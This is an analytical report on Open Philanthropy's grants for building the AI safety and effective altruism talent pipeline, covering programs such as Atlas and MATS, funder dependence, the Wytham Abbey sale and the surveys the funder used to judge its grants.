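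How much this loss matters depends on which careers a grantmaker values. As an invented example, suppose the fellowship leads 4 of every 100 participants to work on AI safety and 6 to work on health or animals, while an AI course leads 8 of every 100 to work on AI safety and none to work in other fields. A grantmaker who counts only work on catastrophic risks would consider the AI course twice as good, while one who values all these careers equally would prefer the fellowship.

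The published results do not show which grantmaker would be right about the real courses. BlueDot estimates that about 6% of people offered a place in 2022 entered AI safety because of the course. CEA has no comparable figure for the fellowship. Li and colleagues count about 2,700 people who held high-impact jobs in 2025 after engaging with CEA's programs in the previous three years, up from about 2,250 in 2024. They explicitly do not credit those programs with all the career changes.

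## Fellowships, workshops and career grants for individuals

Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team funded student groups and online courses, which accept most people who show interest. It also funded programs that select people individually and spend much more on each of them. BlueDot Impact's 2022 course cost about £440 per student, while one scholarship for teenagers that year was worth $50,000.

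### Scholarships and summer programs for teenagers

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder started the Atlas Fellowship in 2022. Their announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, offered about 100 talented students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer program. The program took place in California and taught "thinking tools". Students could also get money and help for their own projects.

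Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $5 million in March 2022, and the FTX Future Fund gave another $5 million, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. Scholarships for 100 students would have used half of the $10 million. If the rest paid for that summer's program and staff, Atlas cost $100,000 per student.

Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December 2022, when it described Atlas as doing research on large-scale talent search as well as running the summer program. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) records another $2 million in April 2023. That November, Atlas announced that it was winding down. FTX had supplied half of the original money, so its collapse probably hurt Atlas. But the collapse doesn't by itself explain why Atlas closed a year later, because Open Philanthropy gave it $3.8 million in the meantime.

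Older summer programs were cheaper. Open Philanthropy once gave SPARC, a two-week program, $180,000 in general support, less than the cost of four Atlas scholarships. In the capacity-building team's 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, seven named ESPR, SPARC's European counterpart, among the four main influences on their careers. Asya Bergal reports that six named Atlas. That is a high count for Atlas because most of its students were still too young to be surveyed, but some of the six may have been staff. One of Bergal's interviewees taught at Atlas, where he met the colleague who later hired him at 80,000 Hours.

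Atlas and the team's own undergraduate scholarship both gave money directly to students. Claire Zabel favored this approach in 2022 because it saved skilled people's time, even though it usually did less good per dollar. She thought that grants to people already deeply involved in the movement could do a lot of good per dollar and per hour, but that there were too few such people to give much money to.

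Atlas fits this argument less well than an ordinary scholarship does, because it also needed instructors and organizers for the summer. Another reason is that its students were years away from doing useful work, which is a long wait if transformative AI arrives soon. A 16-year-old who attended in 2022 would normally finish university around 2028.

### The workshops of 2022

Several short programs for university students took place in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. Icecone was a workshop on AI risk, and Impact Generator was a small series of retreats on catastrophic risks. Redwood Research ran a machine learning bootcamp called MLAB. Another bootcamp, REMIX, taught people to study the inner workings of neural networks. In the 2023 survey, nine people named Redwood among their main influences, seven of them because of MLAB or REMIX.

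The workshops introduced students to people who could offer them work. One student came to an Impact Generator retreat expecting to stay in the area for three days. A bootcamp teacher he met there asked him to be a teaching assistant and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He stayed six weeks, then took a semester off university to intern at Redwood. Two people Bergal interviewed had been to Icecone, and one met several future colleagues there. The other left convinced that AI safety mattered but less convinced that theoretical research was the way to approach it.

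Bergal concludes that an event can change people's careers without being exceptionally well run. She speculates that meeting others at the same stage makes people treat a career change as a real possibility, after only discussing the ideas online. She acknowledges that this is a generalization from anecdotes. A reader who runs online programs wondered how to reproduce the effect without bringing people together in person.

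Kairos, which now supports AI safety groups, has started running workshops for promising young people. Bergal considers such workshops extremely neglected compared with what they achieved in the past.

### Mentored research

Full-time Stanford students started MATS, the largest of the mentoring programs, as a side project and ran a pilot in the winter of 2021–22. Open Philanthropy was supporting it by April 2022. Open Philanthropy's grant pages, including *MATS Research* (2024), list later grants and payments, as do Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2025) and MATS's *Financial Transparency*.

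| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | Support through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2025 | $2,321,550 | Extra research time for the winter 2024–25 cohort | Good Ventures |
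| July 2025 | $11,823,980 | Donation from Coefficient Giving | MATS |

Open Philanthropy filed the two November grants under AI risk and the June 2023 and June 2024 grants under capacity building, so the capacity-building team's yearly totals may leave out some of the money for MATS. MATS lists about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025, five times as much as in 2024. The true growth may have been smaller, because a separate charity, AI Safety Support, paid the stipends of some earlier cohorts.

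The fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 participants. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, but the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, because mentors chose their own participants and often set them difficult tasks. Most participants then did research in Berkeley, where MATS provided housing and an office. Each wrote a research plan and presented their results, and many applied to continue their projects afterward.

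MATS had just cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. It had asked former scholars for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have come for free. MATS acknowledged that it could not ask the people the old rate had failed to attract. It said the cut had made room for about 18 more scholars, but that estimate seems slightly high. The money that paid for 63 stipends at $30 would have paid for 47 at $40, a difference of 16, and MATS would also have to pay for each extra scholar's housing and desk.

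By summer 2026 the program lasted 12 weeks and paid a $15,000 stipend, plus housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing, according to MATS. About 2,200 people applied. An AI model graded the first two stages, about 600 applicants then applied to particular research groups, and about 120 received offers.

Several other programs follow a similar model:

- **Astra Fellowship.** Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, ran it at the same time as MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort and paid the same $4,800 a month. One MATS scholar said that without MATS they would have done Astra instead.
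- **SPAR.** Kairos runs this program remotely, so participants do not have to move to Berkeley or London.
- **ERA.** Open Philanthropy gave $2,344,072 for its AI fellowships in 2025. Catherine Brewer took part when it was still called CERI.
- **Existential Risk Laboratory.** This is a summer program at the University of Chicago, to which Open Philanthropy gave $244,728 in 2025.

### What MATS's alumni did next

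In 2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four cohorts (46%) answered a survey about their careers. MATS reports that 49% of respondents had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. If none of the alumni who didn't respond worked in the field, the combined share would fall from 78% to about 36%. When it advertised its summer 2026 program, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded startups in the field.

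In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on LessWrong. MATS says that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticizes MATS for combining those two answers and for having no comparison group, although it calls MATS one of the most transparent programs it examined. The criticism is fair because "possibly" is compatible with a small effect, and people whom mentors selected for their research ability would probably have published something anyway.

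Before the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely do without it. The answers included independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), alignment research with a mentor (13%) and a technology job unrelated to alignment (21%). So more than a third expected to do alignment research that winter anyway. The answers don't show what the scholars would have done in later years.

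MATS could learn much more about its effect by comparing rejected and accepted applicants than by running another alumni survey. It put about 63 people on its waiting list in 2026, and could compare their later careers with those of the weakest applicants it accepted. Chance evidently plays a large part near the cutoff. MATS (2026) found that application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated scholars, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in but not those ratings. The ratings cover only people who were admitted, so applications may separate strong candidates from weak ones much better across the whole pool.

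In a 2025 survey, MATS alumni most often credited the program with professional connections and a stronger résumé, and mentioned skills less often. This makes the program's effect on the whole field harder to judge, because a stronger résumé may only help an alumnus get a job ahead of another good applicant.

A few alumni also reported harm. One damaged their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while, and another came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and less interested in the work. Three alumni described their jobs as working on AI capabilities, including two on the Anthropic team that does initial model training.

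### The cost of one more researcher

AI Safety Camp, in which teams of newcomers try out research projects, costs much less than MATS. Its staff put the cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant. In a preliminary analysis commissioned by the camp, Arb Research estimated that the program produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent.

MATS cost about $50,000 per person, including the stipend, according to an estimate from around the same time. That seems plausible, since Open Philanthropy's November 2023 grants come to about $42,000 for each of that winter's scholars if all the money went to that cohort. The cost per additional researcher depends on how many scholars take up the work and how many of those would have done it anyway.

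| Assumption about MATS | Cost per additional researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Every scholar becomes a researcher because of MATS | $50,000 |
| 78% do the work, all because of MATS | $64,000 |
| 78% do the work, half of them because of MATS | $128,000 |
| 78% do the work, a quarter of them because of MATS | $256,000 |

On these figures, the camp is cheaper even if every MATS scholar owes their career to the program. At $256,000, MATS would be the better use of money only if its researchers were about 9 to 21 times as valuable as the camp's. Some of its alumni might be that valuable, including the founder of Apollo Research, but the average alumnus would have to be too.

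Holton argued on the EA Forum that funders can't compare the two programs this way, because many people do MATS after the camp. Someone who goes through both might cost $53,000, and both programs could count the same career. Closing MATS to save money would also make the camp less useful to people who need a second step. Holton described the funder's choice as between conversion (bringing new people into the field) and acceleration (helping people already on their way).

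MATS looks better as a way to accelerate careers. If it brings a scholar into the field six months earlier than they would have entered anyway, $50,000 buys an extra half-year of research. That is $100,000 per extra year, on top of the researcher's salary. Whether this is a good price depends on how much a newcomer can contribute in that time, which could be a lot if transformative AI is only a few years away.

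### Grants paid directly to individuals

The capacity-building team also gave hundreds of small grants in 2022 to people who wanted to change careers without joining a program. In late 2023 it advertised for a chief of staff who would, among other tasks, promote its "revamped" Career Development and Transition Funding to people who might lead important projects. Open Philanthropy hoped that more team leaders at AI companies and policy organizations would then have the skills to help prevent a catastrophe. The Century Fellowship also pays individuals directly.

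Zabel's argument about time applies better to these grants than to MATS. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 95% of mentors said that taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects. A career grant does not use mentors' time, but a grantmaker still has to assess each application, which can be a large part of the cost of a small grant.

Many new researchers most value support that money alone does not provide. In the same cohort, 38% of scholars said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS. One earlier alumnus told MATS that working as an independent researcher was "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another, who had applied for AI safety jobs for years, found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

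Direct grants can still be useful before or after a mentored program. Marius Hobbhahn used one from the Long-Term Future Fund to do AI safety research alongside his PhD, before he joined MATS and founded Apollo. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, scholars named funding as an obstacle more often than at the start, while most other obstacles had become less common. When a program trains people faster than employers hire them, demand for such grants grows.

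One grantmaker told Bergal that a career development grant and a policy fellowship had been very important to their career. The grantmaker would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but the two programs made them useful much sooner.

A commenter on Bergal's post suggested insuring people instead of paying them in advance. Coefficient Giving would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to someone who left a job to start a capacity-building project, failed, and could not find other decent work. This would cost at most $300,000 per person. The commenter expected most claims to last only a few months, because people capable of founding such a project can usually find another job. Insurance would cost least if an exaggerated fear of unemployment is stopping good candidates. It would help less with people who need a salary while starting a project.

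### The shortage of places and mentors

In winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford to admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. It gave places to the mentors for whom one more scholar would do the most good, so an experienced mentor could get a fourth scholar before a new mentor got a first. Mentors' time was also limited, and MATS considered it safer to reject a strong applicant than to accept a weak one.

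The number of mentors has since grown faster than the number of participants. The figures for the later cohorts come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Participants | Mentors | Participants per mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20–23 | about 3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

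The average number of participants per MATS mentor has fallen by more than half, although a program short only of mentors would be expected to give each one as many participants as possible. Some mentors may share participants or have time for only one, and Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, still considers strong mentors much rarer than strong applicants. Alumni of the earlier cohorts said the least helpful mentors were generally those with little time or little experience. Adding mentors can therefore increase the number of places more than it increases the amount of good supervision.

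MATS is nevertheless expanding from two cohorts a year to three. If each has about 120 participants, it will train 360 people a year, compared with a total of 446 in its first four years. It will also need to fill about 300 mentor placements a year, either with new mentors or with researchers who take time from their own work more than once. For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to start organizations or training programs. Any who succeed could provide some of the jobs and mentoring that later participants will need.

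## The largest grantees and how far they depend on one funder

In March 2026, Asya Bergal named eight organizations as the capacity-building team's biggest grantees: MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Constellation, BlueDot Impact, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), Tarbell, 80,000 Hours and the events run by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Longview Philanthropy was not on the list but has received grants of similar size.

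Constellation houses AI safety organizations and visiting researchers at its center in Berkeley. According to Good Ventures' *Constellation* (2024), its largest grants pay for research, workshops on alignment, residencies and fellowships. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support* also lists $3.2 million from the separate program on AI risk, so a grantee can have grants from two teams and still depend on one funder.

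The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) supports AI safety groups in London. It received £640,000 over two years for a shared office, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space*. Later grants for its general costs appear in Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2024) and *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025).

Tarbell trains journalists who cover AI. In 2023 the money for its fellowship went through another charity, Training for Good, according to Good Ventures' *Training for Good* (2023). By 2025 the Tarbell Center offered fellows a stipend of up to $70,000 and a nine-month placement at a newsroom such as the Guardian or Bloomberg. FAR.AI does its own research, but the capacity-building team pays for its events and outreach through two-year grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI* (2024) and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI* (2025).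 On top of general support, 80,000 Hours gets grants for marketing, including $2.7 million in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours*.

Longview advises wealthy donors and makes grants for them. Open Philanthropy paid part of Longview's operating costs in 2023 (Good Ventures, *Longview Philanthropy*, 2023) and gave it much more in 2024. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy* (2024) lists the 2024 grant at $15,162,840, while Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* lists it at $15,961,273. The figures differ because the funder sometimes changes a grant after making it.

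| Grantee | Earlier grant | Later grant | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEA | $11,000,000 (June 2023) | $23,153,562 (May 2024) | Good Ventures |
| Constellation | | $16,750,000 (June 2024) | Good Ventures |
| Longview | $4,020,258 (December 2023) | $15,961,273 (October 2024) | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI's events | $1,800,000 (April 2024) | $6,650,000 (April 2025) | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
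| 80,000 Hours | $4,250,000 (October 2023) | $6,600,000 (October 2024) | Open Philanthropy |
| LISA | $739,105 (July 2024) | $1,647,005 (March 2025) | Good Ventures, Good Ventures |
| Tarbell | $999,000 (September 2023) | | Good Ventures |

The later grant is larger in every pair, but only FAR.AI's two grants are known to cover periods of the same length. CEA's increase partly reflects how Open Philanthropy recorded its funding. The May 2024 grant stood at $8,951,781 in October 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support (EVF UK, May 2024)* (2024), and by April 2025 Open Philanthropy had added $14.2 million to it without listing a new grant.

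The 22 grants that Good Ventures lists for CEA since 2017 add up to about $108 million. Some of that money went to projects outside CEA's own programs, including $8,875,000 for a shared office in Harvard Square, $5,318,000 for a shared biosecurity office, and $38,350 to support the book *The Precipice*.

### What share of their income it is

Open Philanthropy's grant pages show how much it gave an organization but not the organization's income from other sources. For three of these organizations, other figures narrow the possible range of Open Philanthropy's share of their funding.

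Open Philanthropy gave $1,125,000 to 80,000 Hours in 2017. Under its rule, the $510,000 renewal could not exceed what other donors had given in 2017. According to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, it also could not exceed $1.25 million. If Open Philanthropy followed its rule, other donors gave at least $510,000 in 2017, so Open Philanthropy gave at most 69% of the total. Its October 2024 grant was about 13 times as large as the renewal. If that grant covers one year, other donors would have to give about $3 million that year to keep Open Philanthropy's share at 69%.

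In the year to June 2024, CEA was part of a larger charity, the British arm of Effective Ventures, whose income was £31.7 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). Open Philanthropy's original May 2024 grant for CEA was worth about £6.9 million, or 22% of that income if the charity counted the whole grant that year. Open Philanthropy's full share was higher, because it had also supported CEA in November 2023. Its share of CEA's own income must have been higher still, since the £31.7 million also covered the charity's other projects.

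FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from multiple funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant, which is only for events, could account for at most 22% of that total, but the total may include other money from Coefficient Giving.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ten donors to the center besides Coefficient Giving. It doesn't give amounts, so one donor may supply most of the money. One of the ten, the EA Infrastructure Fund, has received money from Open Philanthropy.

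### How dependence builds up

General support is money that an organization can spend on anything it does. Grantees like it because they can hire permanent staff and change plans without asking the funder. But salaries and rent are hard to cut quickly, so an organization that has grown on general support needs another grant of about the same size when the first runs out.

CEA received new rounds of general support in January, June and November 2023 and again in May 2024, according to Good Ventures. Short grants suit a funder that is unsure how much it will have to give, as Open Philanthropy was after FTX collapsed. But they make it harder for the grantee to offer long contracts, and staff have to think about what the funder will want in several months.

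A departing funder can ease the loss with an exit grant, a final payment meant to last until the organization finds other donors. The organization then has a year or two to replace support that may have taken a decade to build up. Other donors may also wonder why the funder who knew it best stopped giving.

Reserves buy time, but less of it when one donor is very large. If other donors keep giving and the organization cuts nothing,

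months until the money runs out = months of spending in reserve ÷ share of income lost

An organization with six months of spending in the bank can last a year after losing a donor who supplied half its income, but only seven and a half months if the donor supplied 80%. Building a reserve can be awkward, because a grantee with plenty of cash looks less in need of a renewal, and Coefficient Giving thinks money spent on AI safety now does more good than money spent two years from now.

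A cap on one funder's share of a grantee's budget protects the grantee from growing too fast on a single source. Open Philanthropy's 2018 rule for 80,000 Hours acted as a cap, and its health program generally pays no more than half the budget of established fundraising groups. But a cap can double a loss. If a funder matches other donors dollar for dollar, each side gives $3 million, and the other donors then cut their giving by $1 million, the funder also gives $1 million less and the budget falls from $6 million to $4 million.

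The remaining option is to find more donors, which is Longview's job. Open Philanthropy's funding of Longview's costs may reduce the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy, but it makes Longview dependent too. New donors help most if their fortunes don't rise and fall together. In 2022 FTX, which backed the Future Fund, collapsed, and a fall in Meta's share price reduced Open Philanthropy's assets, so having grants from both funders protected an organization less than it appeared to.

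### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey, a 15th-century manor with 27 bedrooms near Oxford, is the best-known case of a project losing its main funder. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that the charity Effective Ventures buy it as a venue for workshops and retreats, and Open Philanthropy committed the money that November. Good Ventures lists two grants, worth £17,324,697 or about $23.2 million, for the Abbey's purchase, renovation and operation. Cotton-Barratt and his wife also committed a small part of the cost. The charity completed the purchase in April 2022 for £14.9 million, according to *Abbey bought to be altruism retreat put on sale for £15m* (Neate, 2024).

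Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant, had survey evidence that meeting experienced people at events had strongly influenced many careers. Suitable venues near Oxford or San Francisco were often booked far ahead and commonly cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event. Organizers also lost time moving equipment and learning the layout of each new building. Venues supported by the Rockefeller and Brocher foundations were precedents for the plan.

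The price worried Zabel less because Effective Ventures could resell the house. She estimated the real cost at a few million dollars and thought it unlikely that most of the investment would be lost. Money also seemed plentiful, and her team was experimenting with approving ready proposals by default. She had doubts about the refurbishment costs, the speed of the purchase and whether enough suitable events would use the house. Cotton-Barratt, who was driving the project, did not want to run it himself.

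Zabel sat on the board of Effective Ventures while she assessed its grant application. Similarly, Nick Beckstead was a CEA trustee when he investigated CEA's 2017 grant. Some readers considered Zabel's role a clear conflict of interest in a grant of more than £10 million. Another reader replied that Zabel had nothing to gain personally and that a board seat gave the funder better information. But Open Philanthropy could have kept that information and still asked someone else to investigate the grant.

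The savings were uncertain from the start, with the planners' own estimates ranging from a moderate saving to a mild loss. In a discussion under *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, a reader suggested that owning a property costs about 5% of its value each year. For the Abbey, that is £745,000, or about $1 million at the grant's exchange rate. If renting a venue costs $50,000, the Abbey had to replace 20 rentals a year to cover the cost of ownership.

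Then FTX collapsed, the bar for grants rose, and the purchase became public. Critics called the house a castle. One reader thought ordinary people were right to suspect bad management when a charity bought such a grand house based on a calculation it wouldn't share. Another guessed that community builders whose funding had just been cut resented having to defend the purchase. Alexander Berger later regretted that he hadn't objected to it as co-chief executive. He had thought it posed little risk to Open Philanthropy and had missed how much it could hurt people who had no part in the decision.

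Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy evaluated the Abbey again after the funder raised its bar for grants. He counted the rent it saved, the events that would not have happened without it, and the better conversations people might have there. He concluded that these benefits were clearly worth less to the funder than the running costs, though he thought they would have comfortably met the old bar. He also concluded that the capital would do more good elsewhere, so Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the Abbey.

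Oliver Habryka of LessWrong suspected that the funder was selling to protect its reputation, and warned that doing so would encourage online critics to attack other useful projects. He expected the house to stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss, and thought it should stay open in the meantime. Daniel replied that public image was among his top ten considerations but not his top three, and mattered mainly because some groups might avoid the venue. He gave more weight to the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. He acknowledged that he would have looked harder at reputation if the other results had been better, and that this might have changed his recommendation.

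Cotton-Barratt partly agreed with the decision. Staff and maintenance had cost more than he expected, and the project had hosted somewhat fewer excellent events than he had hoped. But he thought it was improving, and that keeping the venue might have looked wise by the early 2030s. A research organizer who had held a retreat there called the event valuable for AI alignment and regretted losing the venue.

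The Abbey's operating money ran out at the end of April 2024, and the building went on sale for £15 million in May. Effective Ventures lowered the price in 2025 and completed the sale on November 11. Civil Society reported a price of £5.95 million, which is 40% of what the charity had paid and about a third of the two grants. The £8.95 million loss on the building alone was about $12 million at the original exchange rate, several times what Zabel had expected the whole project to cost. If the Abbey hosted 20 events a year for two years, that loss was more than £220,000 per event.

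Habryka was right about the price, but that alone doesn't make closing the venue a mistake, because its running costs had already failed Daniel's test regardless of the building's value. The lower price does weaken the separate argument for selling, since a £6 million house ties up much less money than a £15 million one. Effective Ventures said that waiting for a better market would have meant speculating on country estates.

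The charity planned to spend the proceeds on high-impact projects and its own general costs. Zabel had expected such proceeds to replace some future grants, so part of the money may in effect return to the funder.

Formally, the board of Effective Ventures decided to sell the house. As one commenter pointed out, refusing would have damaged its relationship with its main funder and forced it to cover a budget shortfall some other way. It would also have needed a new donor to run the house. The funder had reserved in advance the right to ask for a sale, but a board that depends on one donor for everything else would find any such request hard to refuse.

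### The breakup of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures, formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), consisted of a British and an American charity. Projects such as 80,000 Hours and the present CEA ran their own work, while the two charities employed their staff, held their money and took legal responsibility for them. This arrangement, known as fiscal sponsorship, saves a new project from setting up its own charity, but it also means that trouble at the parent can affect every project.

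The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity after FTX, one of its funders, went bankrupt. In accounts published in November 2023, the charity announced that it would turn its projects into independent organizations and eventually close. The Commission finished its inquiry in May 2024. It found weaknesses in the charity's governance but concluded that the trustees had tried to fix them as soon as they could.

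Open Philanthropy paid for CEA's spinout separately from its general support. Good Ventures lists $990,000 for spinout costs through the American charity and another $460,000 through the British one. Neither grant has a published breakdown, but a project leaving a parent charity usually has to register a new legal entity, move staff and contracts, set up payroll and accounts, and pay lawyers to do much of this. The $1.45 million total is about 6% of CEA's general support grant from the same spring.

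The British charity's income fell to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025, while its spending rose to £37.5 million. Transfers of funds to departing projects would explain at least part of that gap. The charity now expects to wind down in 2026 or later.

Once a project has its own board and bank account, an inquiry into a sister organization is less likely to freeze the project's work. It can also publish its own accounts, which makes it easier to see how much of its income comes from one donor. Independence does not bring a second large donor, and CEA needed the funder's help to become independent.

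### CEA and the turn to AI

CEA has changed its focus less than 80,000 Hours has, which decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI. In the May 2024 grant, Good Ventures still described CEA's work as building and supporting the effective altruism community. CEA's introductory fellowship fits that description, since most of its sessions are about subjects other than AI.

The handover of student groups fits the same pattern. CEA took on the effective altruism groups, and Kairos took on most of the AI safety groups. CEA has therefore kept a general movement going, while much of the new money for AI recruitment goes to other organizations.

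Since 2018 Open Philanthropy has justified its grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) by their effect on catastrophic risks, but has let CEA pursue that goal through a community with several causes. The grants are general support, so CEA can spend some of the money on sessions about poverty and animals. CEA is not quite resisting its funder, because it has not had to give up the funder's money to keep this broader program. If a future grantmaker decided that an AI course did more per dollar, CEA would have until its current grant ended, plus however long its reserves lasted, to find other donors for the program.

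## How the program measured its own results

When a grant to an organization like CEA or 80,000 Hours came up for renewal, the capacity-building team wanted to know whether earlier grants had changed anyone's career. In 2020 and 2023, it surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had led them toward that work. According to Bergal, the team wanted the surveys to help it evaluate its own grants and to inform the funder's view of capacity building as a whole.

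### Whom the funder asked

The 2020 survey was by invitation only. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel asked well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with especially valuable careers, preferably people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. As a rough test, the adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being permanently barred from the field. Zabel then applied her own judgment to the list. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded, and Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200 to complete the survey, which typically took about three hours.

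With help from advisers, the team gave each respondent a numerical weight for the expected value of their career, so that a person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with a weight of 50. Open Philanthropy admitted that this felt "weird and risky". People who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher weights. The team gave the same weight to six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or were close to it, to avoid the awkwardness of ranking them.

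Open Philanthropy reported that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and that 39% had a doctorate or were working on one.

The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at important technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Some of them therefore probably worked for the programs the survey was meant to evaluate.

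### Prompted and unprompted answers

The 2020 survey first asked respondents to think back over their lives since their early teens and list whatever had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They then chose the four most important items. Respondents did not see a list of organizations before answering these questions, and some named "my mom" or their own altruism.

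Later, the survey listed 34 organizations, written works and places for discussion, and asked how much each had helped or hindered the respondent. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. It also asked respondents to pick the three items that had helped them most.

The two methods gave different rankings. By the weighted measures, local effective altruism groups came first or tied for first in the unprompted answers, but fourth or seventh in the prompted ones. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th place to first or second. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own score, because respondents may have credited it with its grantees' work and knew it would see who wrote what.

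In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth also contradicted themselves by putting one organization, work or group among their four main influences, then favoring a different one when they saw the list. A list can remind people of something they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organization. Open Philanthropy could not tell which method was more accurate and recommended giving its four measures about equal weight.

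### What respondents named in 2023

For 2023, Bergal published unprompted answers. She reported that 60% of respondents had named at least one program or organization that her team was funding among their four main influences. The most common answers, with some less common ones for comparison, were:

| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A student group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
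| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

Yudkowsky is an early writer on the dangers of AI, and MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Yudkowsky's writing did about as well as the movement's conference program. The 2020 survey had also found that some individuals' writing influenced respondents as much as organizations did.

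The small counts at the bottom of the table are weak evidence of which program is better, because a difference between five and nine people could easily come from who happened to be in the sample.

Each respondent could name four influences, for a possible total of 1,316 answers. The items in Bergal's full table account for 426 of them. Many of the others presumably named friends, partners, personal traits and rarer influences. The 2020 results look similar, with about 62% of the 867 answers falling outside the specific people, organizations, works and groups that Open Philanthropy counted separately.

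The 60% figure depends partly on how much the team funds. If the team started funding another popular organization, the share would rise without any change in what had influenced people. Some of the influence may also predate the grants. Respondents in 2020 had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 on average, two years before Open Philanthropy's first large grants to CEA and 80,000 Hours.

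### Comparing 2020 with 2023

Open Philanthropy published its 2020 results mainly as shares of answers or points, while Bergal's 2023 figures are shares of people. The unprompted answers from 2020 can be roughly converted to shares of people. Groups and other places for discussion made up about 10% of the answers that Open Philanthropy sorted into specific categories, which is about 33 answers, or at most 15% of respondents.

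| Influence | 2020, unprompted | 2023, unprompted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | about 15%, including non-student groups and forums | 25%, student groups only |
| CEA | under 8% | 12% for its conferences, 2% for CEA itself |
| Future of Humanity Institute | under 8% | 3% |
| MATS | did not exist | 2% |

Student groups seem to have become more important between the 2020 and 2023 surveys, but the two may not be comparable. The 2020 survey targeted people whose promise had recently become clear, and the 2023 sample may have had a different mix of ages and professions. Staff also sorted the written answers by hand both times. Someone who wrote "the EA community" in 2020 may have met that community through a student group, but Open Philanthropy did not count such answers as groups. Conferences are also hard to compare, because most of CEA's points in 2020 came from its conferences, which the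 2023 results list separately.

The prompted questions make groups look less important. Bergal and Zabel reported in *[AMA] Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships* (2022) that respondents gave groups 6–7% of the credit they gave to all sources connected with effective altruism. Student groups received two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or about 4–5% of the total. So a student group can be one of the four main influences for a quarter of the field and still deserve far less than a quarter of the credit.

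### How the results steered money

The survey was part of the research that led Zabel to spend less time evaluating existing grantees. Enough respondents had credited those grantees, even unprompted, to make her more confident in their work.

The 2020 survey also changed the team's view of how much projects differ in impact. Rose and Zabel had previously thought that a few might have had more than 100 times the impact of the others. The highest-scoring of the 34 items had about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none had more than 10% of the total. If the differences are smaller, a funder loses less by supporting several good organizations without working out which one is best. But Open Philanthropy did not adjust the scores for cost, so they can't show where another dollar would do the most good.

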